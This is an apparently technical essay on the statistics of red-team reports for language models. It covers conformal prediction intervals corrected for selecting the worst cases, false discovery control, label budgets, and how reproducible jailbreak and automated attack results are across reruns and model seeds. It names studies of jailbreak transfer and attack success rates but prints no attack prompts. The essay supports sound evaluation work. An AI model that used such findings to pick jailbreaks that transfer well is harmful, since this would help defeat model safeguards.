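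Simultaneous coverage can be obtained from the other guarantees by raising the coverage of each interval. If K is fixed at 20 and each interval has 99.5% coverage given selection, the chance that any of them misses is at most 20 × 0.5%, or 10%. But a finite interval at 99.5% needs at least 199 labelled cases that remain comparable with the reported one after selection. Few red-team exercises will have that many near the top of the ranking, so most reports should avoid claiming that all their intervals hold.

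### Combining a list with intervals

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* that the false discovery rate is a special case of the false coverage rate. If every case on a list gets the same interval, "above 7", the interval misses a case's score exactly when that case is a false alarm. Conformal selection starts with a fixed interval and looks for cases where it is likely to hold. The interval methods take the selected cases as given and compute an interval for each that is likely to contain its score.

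Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 30 images, each showing a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. Ordinary 90% prediction sets missed the right answer for three images. Nine of the sets were useless because they contained all three answers. Such sets can't miss, so dropping them left three misses among 21 sets and raised the miss rate from 10% to 14%. Jin and Ren's correction reduced the misses to two, but it also expanded five of the 21 sets to include all three answers. An evaluator who corrects her intervals for selection may likewise find that some become too wide to support the claims that made her pick those cases.

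Li and colleagues' method first chooses a useful set for each image, then decides which sets are trustworthy enough to report. It reported 21 useful sets, two of which missed. With so few images, this result is only an illustration, but Li and colleagues also prove that the method controls the false coverage rate. Solomon and colleagues choose the set and decide whether to report it in a single step. Both approaches suit an evaluator who can leave cases out, but not one who must report on each of the 20 worst.

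She can also use conformal selection to make the list and then build an interval for each case on it. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) describes an early way to do this, which Jin and Ren say controls the false coverage rate only approximately for such lists. Their method gives exact coverage given selection, using the construction in the next section. A case may be on the list of those above 7 and still have an interval that extends below 7, because the list allows for some false alarms and the interval has to account for the possibility that this case is one of them.

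### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the evaluator to fix the level q in advance. In practice, she may try 5%, get an empty list, try 10%, and stop when she has enough cases. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) imitated this using data on how strongly drugs bind to their targets. They started at 5% and raised the level by five percentage points at a time until the list held at least 5% of the test cases. The true share of false discoveries was higher than the level at which they stopped.

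They also point out that the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions. Readers of a red-team report have only one list, and its share of false alarms can be well above that average.

Song and colleagues give an upper limit on the share of false alarms that holds for every cut-off at once, with a stated probability such as 90%. The method works because, if the expert labels were known, the ranks of the new cases among the labelled ones would follow a distribution that doesn't depend on the judge or the data. They simulate those ranks many times and draw a curve that, with 90% probability, stays above the number of cases that would pass each cut-off. The same curve limits the number of mild cases on the list. If the curve's limit is 15 mild cases at some cut-off and the list there contains 60 cases, at most 25% of the list is mild. The evaluator can look at every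 cut-off before choosing one.

On the drug data, the limit held at all cut-offs in 92 of 100 runs, in line with the intended 90%. Because the limit is meant to cover all cut-offs at once, it tends to be loose at any single one, so an evaluator who is willing to commit to one cut-off in advance can usually get a tighter limit.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is nothing to find. To calculate one, the evaluator needs a score that rises with the judge's rating and falls as the expert label rises. She computes it for each labelled case, and for the new case as if its label were exactly at the severity threshold. The e-value is the new case's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores. For a list of the k cases with the largest e-values, the estimated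 share of false alarms is

m / (k × the kth largest e-value),

or 1 if that is smaller. In a pool of 1,000, if the 20th largest e-value is 500, the estimate for a list of 20 is 1,000/(20 × 500), or 10%. An e-value can't exceed n + 1, so this again requires at least 499 labelled cases.

This matches how people write red-team reports, where the space available usually settles the number of cases and the evaluator needs to find out the error rate. She may choose k after seeing all the estimates. The guarantee is that the true share of false alarms divided by the estimated share averages at most 1. It doesn't limit the share on each list, and in Zhu and Simeone's experiments the true share sometimes exceeded the estimate. A simultaneous limit like the one Song and colleagues use was more cautious in those experiments but gave looser estimates. Quoting the Benjamini–Hochberg level after choosing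 it was unreliable, because the same ratio then averaged more than 1.

Zhu and Simeone's guarantee also holds if the evaluator picks the severity threshold after seeing the labelled sample and the judge scores, as long as she fixed the score formula beforehand. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 because the list looked too short could invalidate conformal selection's guarantee.

Intervals allow some of the same freedom, since Jin and Ren's selection rule may depend on the data. But the method has to rerun that rule with labelled cases swapped in for the reported case, and an evaluator who adjusts the list by eye until it looks right has no rule to rerun. She should write the rule down before she sees the results, including what she will do if the first list is too short.

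## Building the interval for the K worst-scoring cases

Jin and Ren repair the rank argument by comparing a reported case only with labelled cases that the selection rule would also have picked. These cases form the reference set, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. They call the method JOMI (Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference) because it extends an older "Mondrian" method that divides cases into classes and calibrates each separately.

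### Swapping a labelled case with a reported one

To check whether a labelled case belongs in the reference set, the evaluator swaps it with the reported case and reruns the selection rule. The labelled case moves into the unlabelled pool, where the rule may use its judge score but not its label. The reported case moves into the labelled sample with a proposed label. If the rule selects the labelled case from the pool, that case belongs in the reference set.

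The nine invented cases used earlier to explain split conformal prediction have judge scores of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.5, 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 and 9.0. In this example there are also five unlabelled cases, scoring 3.0, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 8.0, and the report features the two highest. To build an interval for the case that scored 8.0, the evaluator swaps it with case E, which scored 6.0. The unlabelled scores are now 3.0, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 6.0. E is in the top two, so it belongs in the reference set. If she instead swaps in case B, which scored 5.0, the top two are 6.5 and 5.5, so B does not belong. The cases that scored 7.0 and 9.0 would also be in the top two if swapped in, so the reference set has three cases.

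E passes even though it scored lower than both reported cases, because it only has to score above 5.5, the highest score left out of the report.

If the selection rule uses the expert labels in the labelled sample, as conformal selection does, the reference set can change with the label the evaluator proposes. A rule that uses only judge scores and other features gives the same reference set for every proposed label.

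### The interval and its guarantee

Write V(x, y) for the nonconformity score of a case with features x and label y, and Rⱼ(y) for the reference set of reported case j when its proposed label is y. The interval for case j contains every label y for which

V(Xⱼ, y) ≤ the (1 − α) quantile of {Vᵢ : i in Rⱼ(y)} ∪ {+∞}.

With r reference cases, this quantile is the entry at position (1 − α)(r + 1), rounded up, in the sorted list.

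Jin and Ren's main theorem has two conditions. The first, as before, is that the order of the labelled cases must not affect the selection. The rule "report every case that scores above the most recently labelled severe case" would break this condition. The second is that the labelled cases and the reported case are exchangeable, given the features of the other unlabelled cases. This holds if the experts label a random sample of the pool.

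Under these conditions, the interval contains the expert label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the case. If no two nonconformity scores are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α plus the average of 1/(r + 1), so coverage is close to the stated level unless the reference set is very small. To get the stricter guarantees, which condition on how many cases the rule picked or on which ones, the evaluator admits a labelled case to the reference set only if the rerun also picks the same number of cases, or the same places in the pool. This can leave her fewer reference cases.

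Rounding up makes the coverage slightly higher than necessary. With 30 reference cases and α = 10%, the position is 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, which rounds up to 28, and the coverage is 28/31, or 90.3%. Jin and Ren's randomised version removes the excess. It draws a number U at random between 0 and 1 and keeps a label y if

(number of reference scores below V(Xⱼ, y) + U × (1 + number equal to it)) / (r + 1) ≤ 1 − α.

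With 30 reference cases and no ties, this amounts to using the 28th smallest score nine times in ten and the 27th otherwise, which gives exactly 90%. (The formula printed in the paper counts the reference scores above V(Xⱼ, y) instead of those below. That would keep the worst-fitting labels and drop the best, so it is presumably a slip.)

Randomising helps most when there are many ties, as with yes/no labels. The ordinary version is probably better for a published report, because randomising could give two people different intervals from the same data, and an evaluator could redraw U until she liked the result.

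### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the expert labels the reported case. We pool it with the n labelled cases, ignore which is which, and leave the other unlabelled cases as they are. By the second condition, each of the n + 1 pooled cases is equally likely to have been the originally unlabelled one.

For each case in the bag, we ask whether the rule would have picked it if it had been the unlabelled case and the rest had been the labelled sample. By the first condition, the order of the rest makes no difference, so the answer depends only on which cases are in the bag. The answer is yes for some number s of the n + 1 cases. The reported case must be one of those s, because the rule picked it. All the cases in the bag were equally likely to be the unlabelled one, so these s cases remain equally likely given that the rule picked the unlabelled case.

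The reported case's nonconformity score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the s scores, so the rank argument applies. Given the contents of the bag, the rule selects the case with probability s/(n + 1). The probability that the rule selects it and the interval contains its label is at least (1 − α)s/(n + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first shows that, given selection, the interval contains the label with probability at least 1 − α. This is true for every possible bag, so it is also true on average.

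The evaluator can't look in the bag, but she can get the same information from the swaps. When the true label is filled in, swapping applies the same test to each labelled case, so the reference set consists of the other s − 1 cases. She doesn't know the true label, so she tries every possible label and builds a separate reference set for each. The true label is one of those she tries, and she keeps it with the stated probability.

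Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof for rules that treat labelled and unlabelled cases alike, such as "every case with a judge score above 8". The cases that pass such a rule, labelled or not, are still exchangeable once we know which ones passed. Jin and Ren need the swap because the rule "the K highest-scoring unlabelled cases" ranks only the unlabelled cases.

### The shortcut for the K highest scores

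When the report covers the K cases with the highest judge scores, the reference set is every labelled case that scores above the highest-scoring case left out of the report. If a labelled case replaces a reported one, all other scores stay the same, so the labelled case is in the top K exactly when it scores above that case. The evaluator can therefore find the reference set without rerunning anything.

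All K reported cases have the same reference set. A swap that passes also leaves the rest of the selection unchanged, so the guarantee holds given the exact set of selected cases, with no further requirement.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* had already derived the same intervals. Its method applies one cut-off to the labelled and unlabelled cases and calibrates on the labelled cases that pass. The paper's first theorem doesn't cover the top K, because the cut-off for the top K depends only on the unlabelled cases. The paper handles rankings separately, by loosening the cut-off slightly for the labelled cases. It proves that the intervals control the false coverage rate, and Jin and Ren showed that they also meet the stricter guarantee. In the paper's application to house prices, ordinary 90% intervals contained the price for 61.51% of the selected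 houses on average, compared with 91.43% for the corrected intervals.

### An invented example with 2,000 unlabelled cases

Suppose a red-team exercise produces 2,300 cases, with severity on a scale from 0 to 10. The evaluator picks 300 at random for experts to label, which leaves 2,000 unlabelled. She reports the 200 unlabelled cases with the highest judge scores. The highest judge score among the other 1,800 is 6.7, and 30 of the labelled cases score above it. We would expect about that many, since each labelled case has a 201 in 2,001 chance of scoring above the 201st highest of 2,000 unlabelled scores.

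She worries mainly that the report will overstate how severe these cases are, so she wants a lower bound. Her nonconformity score is the judge score minus the expert label, which is large when the judge has overstated the severity. If the cutoff is q, the interval contains every label at or above the judge score minus q.

For a 90% bound from 30 reference cases, she takes the 28th smallest nonconformity score. The five largest scores are 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7 and 4.4, so the 28th smallest is 3.3. Without the correction, she would have used all 300 labelled cases and taken the 271st smallest score, which is 1.9. Here are the results for a reported case with a judge score of 8.2.

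| Method | Score used as the cutoff | Cutoff | 90% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled cases, no correction | 271st smallest of 300 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| All labelled cases, stricter error rate | 298th smallest of 300 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Reference cases only | 28th smallest of 30 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The uncorrected bound would let her write that an expert would rate this case at 6.3 or more, but the corrected bound supports only 4.9 or more. The judge overstated severity by more than 1.9 in 29 of the 300 labelled cases, including 14 of the 30 reference cases. The uncorrected bound would therefore have been too high for almost half of the labelled cases that scored as highly as the ones in the report.

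The middle row shows an older correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* adapted to conformal prediction. It uses the whole labelled sample but multiplies the permitted error rate by the share of cases reported, so reporting 200 of 2,000 cases turns 10% into 1%. In this example the result is close to JOMI's, because most of the judge's largest errors are in the reference set. But the older correction lowers the bound by the same amount when the judge is no worse on high-scoring cases than on others, and Jin and Ren found it too cautious in their experiments.

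If the evaluator also wants an upper bound, she can combine two 95% bounds. The lower one uses the largest of the 30 nonconformity scores, 4.4, and the upper one uses the smallest, say −0.3. The resulting interval, 3.8 to 8.5, covers about half of the scale, but it shows that the judge's 8.2 is near the top of the plausible range.

All 200 bounds depend on the same 30 cases, so they tend to fail together. On average, at most 20 of the 200 will be too high. But if the cases are independent draws, more than 40 will be too high in about one report in 20, when the judge did unusually well on the reference cases. The report should therefore describe 10% as an average over many such exercises.

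The 30 high-scoring labelled cases may also be worth including in the report. The evaluator can print their expert labels and use the cases as the reference set for the unlabelled ones. Jin and Ren also cover selecting the highest scores among labelled and unlabelled cases together, where the reference set is again the labelled cases above the cut-off.

### Why one cutoff does not suit every reported case

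Subtracting 3.3 from every judge score gives the right coverage for the 200 cases as a group, but not at each rank. The invented errors are typical of the normal model used earlier, here with an average severity of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both severity and the judge's error. Under that model, the chance that the bound is too high rises steeply with the judge score.

| Judge score | Bound from the raw judge score | Chance that it is too high | Bound from an adjusted prediction |
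|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 3.5 | 4% | 4.0 |
| 8.2 | 4.9 | 13% | 4.7 |
| 9.5 | 6.2 | 30% | 5.4 |

The last column uses a better nonconformity score, the best prediction of the expert label minus the label itself. In this model, the best prediction halves the judge score's distance from the average of 4, so a judge score of 8.2 gives a prediction of 6.1. The 28th smallest of 30 nonconformity scores is typically about 1.4, and the resulting bounds exceed the expert label about 10% of the time at every judge score.

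She needs separate data, such as expert labels from an earlier exercise, to work out the adjustment, because fitting it to the 300 labelled cases would break the guarantee. If the adjustment is wrong, the guarantee for the group still holds, but the errors will again fall unevenly across the ranks. The adjustment is therefore an easy improvement for anyone who has old labels. The single worst case still needs its own calculation, and would usually have no reference cases in a sample of this size.

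### Rules that need the full swap

Many reports choose cases by a rule other than taking the top K. Suppose an evaluator reports the highest-scoring case in each of ten harm categories. For each reported case, she has to swap in each labelled case in turn and rerun the rule. With 300 labelled cases, that makes 3,000 reruns, which a computer can do quickly. A labelled malware case joins the reference set if it outscores all the remaining unlabelled malware cases, even when the reported case is about fraud. The reference set therefore mixes categories, and the guarantee applies to that mix. If she wants to make a claim about fraud specifically, she should treat the fraud cases as a separate pool.

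Jin and Ren allow any selection rule that ignores the order of the labelled cases, including optimisation software whose workings the evaluator doesn't know. For example, the software might choose the set of cases with the highest total judge score that reviewers can read in 40 hours.

If a selection rule uses expert labels, the evaluator would in principle have to rerun it for every possible label of the reported case, but the common rules have shortcuts. Conformal selection uses the reported case's proposed label only to check whether it is above the severity threshold, so the evaluator needs just two reference sets, one for labels above the threshold and one for the rest. The two sets can have different cutoffs, so the result may be two separate ranges of labels instead of one interval. This rarely happened in Jin and Ren's experiments on conformal selection.

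An evaluator might also report only the cases whose ordinary conformal intervals lie entirely above 7. A swap changes one entry in the sorted list that sets the cutoff for those intervals, so the cutoff can move by at most one place. Jin and Ren use this to quickly calculate a slightly wider interval, and its coverage in their experiments was still very close to the stated level.

*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) removes the requirement that order not matter. Its method suits an evaluator who reviews cases as they arrive and decides on each using the labels so far. She shuffles the labelled cases and the new case, which she gives a proposed label, into many random orders instead of swapping pairs. She reruns the selection rule on each order and keeps the orders in which it picks the last case. She then compares the new case's nonconformity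 score with the scores of the last cases in the orders she kept. When order doesn't matter, the method reduces to JOMI.

Zheng and Jin still assume that the cases themselves are exchangeable. Their method allows for an evaluator whose decisions depend on what came before, but not for attackers who learn from earlier attempts and so change the kind of case that comes next.

### Tests on drugs and hospital patients

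Jin and Ren ran the experiment most like a severity report, on how strongly drugs bind to their targets. A neural network predicts a numerical outcome, and the nonconformity score is the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome. They trained the network on 20% of the data and split the rest at random into equal labelled and test halves, repeating the split 100 times for each of ten trained networks. Ordinary intervals missed more often than the stated rate for the drug-target pairs with the highest predicted binding and less often for those with the lowest. JOMI came close to the stated rate for both groups, with longer intervals for the top pairs, where the predictions were less reliable.

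The HIV screening data had 41,127 compounds and a yes/no outcome. Jin and Ren used the same kind of split, again for 1,000 runs in total, and selected the K compounds with the highest or lowest predictions, with K ranging from 20 to 15,000. Whether ordinary conformal prediction covered too much or too little depended on the nonconformity score. When the score was one minus the predicted probability of the proposed answer, ordinary sets missed too often for the compounds with the highest predictions and too rarely for those with the lowest. The pattern reversed with a second score, which adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely answer until it reaches the proposed one. JOMI's coverage was valid with both scores. The second score produced many ties, which made the coverage visibly higher than necessary, and randomising corrected this.

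Correcting for selection can therefore strengthen an evaluator's claims as well as weaken them. If a judge is unreliable on borderline cases but rarely wrong about blatant ones, its errors near the top of the ranking will be smaller than average. Ordinary lower bounds for the worst cases would then be too low, and JOMI would raise them. The evaluator can find out which way the correction will go by comparing the errors in the reference set with those in the whole labelled sample, as in the 2,000-case example.

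Jin and Ren also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 3,000 labelled patients and 2,000 test patients in each of 500 runs. They tried three selection rules. The first chose patients under a limit on total cost, using invented costs because the records contained none. The second chose patients whose ordinary prediction intervals were no longer than five days, and the third chose those whose ordinary intervals ended below six days. Ordinary intervals missed too often under all three rules at the error rates people normally use. JOMI's intervals were wider and had the stated coverage. The result for the second rule matters because people tend to trust short intervals more.

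None of these are safety data. Nobody appears to have published a test of JOMI on red-team cases, although such a test would be easy to miss. The nearest work on language models is about when a model should answer a question and when it should abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the system answers if an uncertainty score is below a threshold chosen to keep the average error on answered questions under some limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also addresses how to choose this threshold, and notes that a prediction set is less useful when a system must give one answer or none. This work is closer to conformal selection than to JOMI, because it selects the cases where the model seems most reliable and produces no interval for how bad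 any one case is.

The experiments also favoured JOMI in two ways. In the largest ones, the labelled set was as big as the test set, so even the top 20 compounds out of more than 16,000 had about 21 reference cases on average. An evaluator who reports the top 20 of 2,000 cases and has 300 labels can expect about three reference cases, which is too few for a 90% bound. The researchers also split their data at random, which made the labelled and test cases exchangeable, so the theorem already guaranteed coverage. The experiments therefore mainly show how wide JOMI's intervals are and how badly the ordinary ones fail. A more informative test for red teaming would take the labelled cases from one exercise and the reported cases from the next.

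## Counting the labels needed, and when to measure again instead

The method in the previous section works only if enough labelled cases score as highly as the reported ones. An evaluator can estimate how many there will be before labelling any cases. The estimate often shows that it would be better to label the reported cases themselves, or to run their prompts again.

### The expected size of the reference set

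Take one labelled case together with the m unlabelled ones. If all of them are exchangeable and no two judge scores are equal, the labelled case is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. It belongs in the reference set if it scores above the highest-scoring case left out of the report, which means that at most K unlabelled cases score above it. It must therefore have one of the top K + 1 ranks, and the chance of that is (K + 1)/(m + 1). With n labelled cases, the expected number of reference cases is

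n(K + 1) / (m + 1).

The minimum useful number comes from the position of the cutoff. With r reference cases, the cutoff is entry number (1 − α)(r + 1), rounded up, and the last of the r + 1 entries is infinity. The cutoff is therefore finite only if

r ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A one-sided bound therefore needs at least 9 reference cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

| Cases reported (K) | Expected reference cases from 300 labels | Labels needed to average 9 | Labels needed to average 19 |
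|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 9,005 | 19,010 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 858 | 1,811 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 354 | 746 |
| 200 | 30.1 | 90 | 190 |

With 300 labels and a report on the top 20, the chance of getting nine or more reference cases is less than 1%, so the 90% bound will almost always be the bottom of the scale. Even 858 labels give a finite bound only about 52% of the time, because nine is the average number of reference cases at that size. She needs nearly 1,400 labels to get a finite bound nine times in ten.

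She could settle for less confidence. The largest of three nonconformity scores gives a bound with 75% coverage, since the reported case's score is equally likely to have any of the four ranks when added to those three. If her selection rule uses only judge scores, she may choose this level after counting the reference cases but before looking at their errors, because the guarantee holds for each possible number of cases.

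A bound from very few reference cases also depends heavily on which cases happen to be drawn. The stated coverage is an average over labelled samples, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" sample may lead to poor coverage. If the cases are independent draws, a bound based on the largest of nine errors has a true coverage below 80% in 13% (0.8⁹) of labelled samples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses synthetic data to show how much true coverage varies at different sample sizes, and finds little variation with 1,000 calibration cases. At a stated level of 90%, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 cases, 3 with 100, and 9 with nine.

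### Why the single worst case needs its own calculation

When a report covers only the highest-scoring case, the reference set consists of the labelled cases that score above the second-highest unlabelled case. With 300 labels, this set will be empty about three times in four. Labelling half the pool would not solve the problem, because the set would still contain just under two cases on average.

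If a report gives bounds for 200 cases, calibrated on 30 reference cases, the guarantee does not cover the bound on the highest-scoring case when that case is singled out for the headline. The proof requires each of the comparable cases to be equally likely to be the reported one. A labelled case with a judge score of 6.8 could easily have been one of the top 200 but could not have been the highest-scoring of all 2,000, so its error doesn't show how far the judge overstates the severity of the highest-scoring case.

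The guarantee for the 200 cases allows the bound for the top case to be wrong every time. If that bound always failed and the other 199 never did, coverage would still be 99.5%. Under the normal model from the previous section, on a scale with no upper limit, the 90% bound for the highest-scoring of 2,000 cases would be too high about 60% of the time.

### Labelling the reported cases themselves

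If the report covers 20 existing transcripts and the question is how severe an expert would find them, the expert can read those 20. This requires 20 labels instead of 858 or more.

The comparison changes as the report gets longer. Labelling every reported case costs K labels, while an average of nine reference cases requires about 9(m + 1)/(K + 1) labels drawn from the whole pool. The costs are equal when

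K(K + 1) = 9(m + 1),

which is at about K = 134 for 2,000 unlabelled cases. Below that number, it is cheaper to label the reported cases. An evaluator may already have a labelled sample, for instance because she used one to check the judge, and then the bounds cost her nothing extra. She should still count the reference cases before promising anything.

If she needs labels only to calibrate the bounds, a random sample of the whole pool is wasteful. In the top-20 example, about 297 of the 300 labels go to cases that never enter the reference set. She could instead take the 29 highest-scoring cases, draw nine at random for the expert to label, and use those nine to build bounds for the other 20. The labelled and unlabelled cases in this group are exchangeable because she chose at random which ones to label.

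This design reduces the number of labels needed to nine, and the nine labelled cases can go in the report too. But it saves only 20 labels compared with having the expert read all 29, and the bounds vary as much as any others based on nine errors. The design makes more sense for the top 230, where 30 random labels would provide bounds for the other 200. The nine labels also don't measure the judge's errors elsewhere in the pool, and the design doesn't help with the single worst case.

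An expert may also label the same response differently the second time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), one of the researchers labelled model responses as harmful or not, and later relabelled 124 of them under new identifiers and in a new order. The two labels matched for 115 responses, or 93%. Many of the responses were chosen because they were difficult for an automated grader, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. But borderline cases are common near any severity threshold, and a second reading of the few most prominent ones takes little time.

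### Running the prompt again

An expert label describes one output. If the report claims that a prompt works reliably, someone has to run the prompt again.

In the example at the start, an evaluator tried each of 1,000 prompts ten times and reported one that had drawn five harmful answers, although its true rate of harmful answers was 10%. Suppose she runs that prompt another 100 times and gets 11 harmful answers. The exact 95% interval for the rate is then 5.6% to 18.8%. It contains every rate at which counts of 11 or more and 11 or fewer would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. Unlike the interval from the original ten attempts, it includes the true rate.

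The new interval needs no correction for selection, because she chose the prompt before making the new attempts. This holds only if she leaves out the original ten attempts. Pooling all 110 attempts would give 16 successes, or 14.5%. If the prompt's true rate were 10%, the pooled rate would still average 13.6%, because she chose the prompt for its five successes in the original ten.

She also has to avoid selecting a second time. If she reruns 20 prompts 100 times each and all of them have a true rate of 10%, the highest of the 20 new rates will be about 16% on average. She can publish all 20 results, or choose the headline prompt from the first round and keep it whatever the second round shows. Either option avoids the second selection, but rerunning the prompts doesn't correct for bias in the judge.

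Splitting the original attempts avoids the need for new ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 responses from each of 150 small models to about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. To find out how often a model's worst prompts worked, they chose the worst tenth using half of the responses and calculated the success rate from the other half, so luck in the half used for selection couldn't raise the rate.

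Splitting the responses works better for a group of prompts than for a single one. Chang and colleagues averaged over 322 prompts, so ten responses to each were plenty. For a single prompt, five successes in the ten held-out responses would give an interval of 19% to 81%, though it would avoid the selection bias.

The second half must also contain real measurements. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that choose a policy using one model of the data and then estimate its benefit using another. Training the two models on separate halves of the data did not rule out false gains except under strict conditions on the models. A red-team evaluator would run a similar risk if she chose prompts using half of the attempts and then had a model predict their performance instead of counting successes in the other half.

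### How well red-team results repeat

Single runs are often misleading even for plain requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on different runs.

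For one of the four models, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, but 83% of that model's responses were refusals, and consistent refusals are easy to reproduce. In all four models, requests that drew more compliance had less stable labels. A report on the worst cases focuses on those requests, so its single-run results are probably less repeatable than average.

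Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how consistently an automated attack succeeds on the same requests when the whole attack is rerun. They ran the same search for working prompts three times, with different random seeds, using 100 harmful requests against a small open model with no added safeguards. For each pair of runs, they correlated the lists of requests on which the attack succeeded. The correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62.

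The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and at that rate a correlation of 0.62 means that two runs agree on about 85% of requests, not 62%. An attack that succeeded on a request in one run would succeed again in another about 90% of the time, while one that failed would succeed in another about 28% of the time. In this experiment, a failed attack was therefore weaker evidence of safety than a successful one was of vulnerability.

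The grader contributed less to the variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed had an automated grader judge every response from one run again, and the majority verdicts from two separate sets of judgments had an average correlation of 0.93. Individual judgments were less stable, and 4.7% of pairs of judgments on identical text were opposite.

A rerun may not reproduce the original output even with randomness switched off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts on the model, always taking the most probable next token, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The usual cause was a near-tie between two tokens, which tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic could settle either way. An evaluator should therefore save the original transcript.

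A rerun also has to allow the same number of attempts, organised in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attack methods on 50 requests to one model. The first method succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%. They then changed each method's limit to five responses per request and reorganised the first method's search. The first method's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

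The reversal is much larger than chance differences among 50 requests would explain. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so nobody knows how much the four rates would vary from run to run. They also changed two things at once for the first method, so the number of responses may not be the whole explanation. Someone who reran only the second version could wrongly conclude that the original ranking had failed to replicate, when she had measured something else.

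### When measuring again is impossible or expensive

Some models become unavailable before anyone can check a finding. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a model is no longer accessible after its shutdown date. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, although some developers may be able to keep access longer by arranging dedicated capacity. The company that made a model may still be able to run it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and that it may one day reopen access to older ones.

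A successor model is a poor substitute for the original when testing a particular prompt. Chang and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random training seeds and tested 91 attack templates, each of which can carry many different requests. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from a new pretraining run on the same data in only 27% of comparisons. When only the seed of the later safety training changed, the figure was 67%.

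Groups of prompts carried over between models much better. The worst tenth of prompts for one model succeeded only about 7% less often, in relative terms, on a model from another pretraining run. Testing a successor may therefore show whether a set of prompts is still dangerous, even if it can't confirm the headline case. These models had at most a billion parameters, and a commercial successor usually differs from its predecessor in much more than the random seed.

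Long agent runs can be repeated, but repeating them takes a lot of time and money. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer terminal, describes benchmark trials that take up to two hours and hundreds of model calls. At two hours per run, rerunning 20 cases 100 times each would take 4,000 hours of computing, although many runs could happen at once. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a common software-engineering benchmark at several hundred dollars. For the most expensive model it lists, one pass through a more demanding benchmark cost over $2,200.

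Evaluators therefore use few repetitions. *Mid-Harness* uses three runs per task and cites cost as the reason for not running more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that most of the benchmarks it takes from a large public leaderboard record only one trial per task. If an attack succeeds in three out of three fresh attempts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 29% to 100%. This shows that the model's failure was not a rare accident, but not that it happens most of the time.

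In a trial of whether a model helps beginners do a difficult task, participants who have learned the task can't start again as beginners, so each repetition needs new recruits. An incident with a real user may be impossible to repeat, because the outcome depended on what that person believed and did at the time.

In many of these situations the transcript still exists, and an expert can label its severity without access to the model. A conformal interval is most useful when the missing label comes from an expensive measurement. Suppose a developer has run human trials on a random sample of high-scoring transcripts to measure how much each one helps a beginner. She could use the results to bound the outcome for similar transcripts that she can't afford to test. This is close to the drug-discovery problem, where the missing label is a laboratory result, and it also requires enough comparable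 cases with known outcomes.

### Checking coverage with the labelled sample

Before publishing bounds, an evaluator can test the procedure on cases whose labels she already has. Suppose she has 300 labelled cases and plans to report the top 200 of 2,000 unlabelled ones, or one in ten. She draws 200 of the 300 at random to act as the labelled sample and hides the labels of the other 100. From those 100, she selects the ten with the highest judge scores and builds a 90% bound for each from about 22 reference cases. Then she reveals the ten labels and counts how many bounds were too high.

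She repeats this with, say, 1,000 random splits. To get the miss rate, she divides the total misses by the total reported cases, which is how Jin and Ren evaluate coverage in their experiments. The miss rate should be no more than about 10%. She should also record how often the bound was the bottom of the scale, since such a bound can never miss.

She can also build ordinary bounds from all 200 labelled cases in each split and count their misses to see how much the correction for selection matters for her judge. If she counts misses separately for the highest-scoring case in each split, she can see whether the bounds miss more often for that case than for the other nine. All the splits reuse the same 30 or so high-scoring cases, so more repetitions make the estimates more precise for this sample but add no information about new cases.

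The random split already guarantees the right coverage on average, as in the drug and hospital experiments, so a clear failure of this check points to a mistake in the code or a selection rule that breaks the conditions. A judge tuned on all 300 labels would pass, because the tuning helps equally in both parts of the split, but its bounds could still fail on new cases. The check would also miss any difference between the labelled cases and those in the real report.

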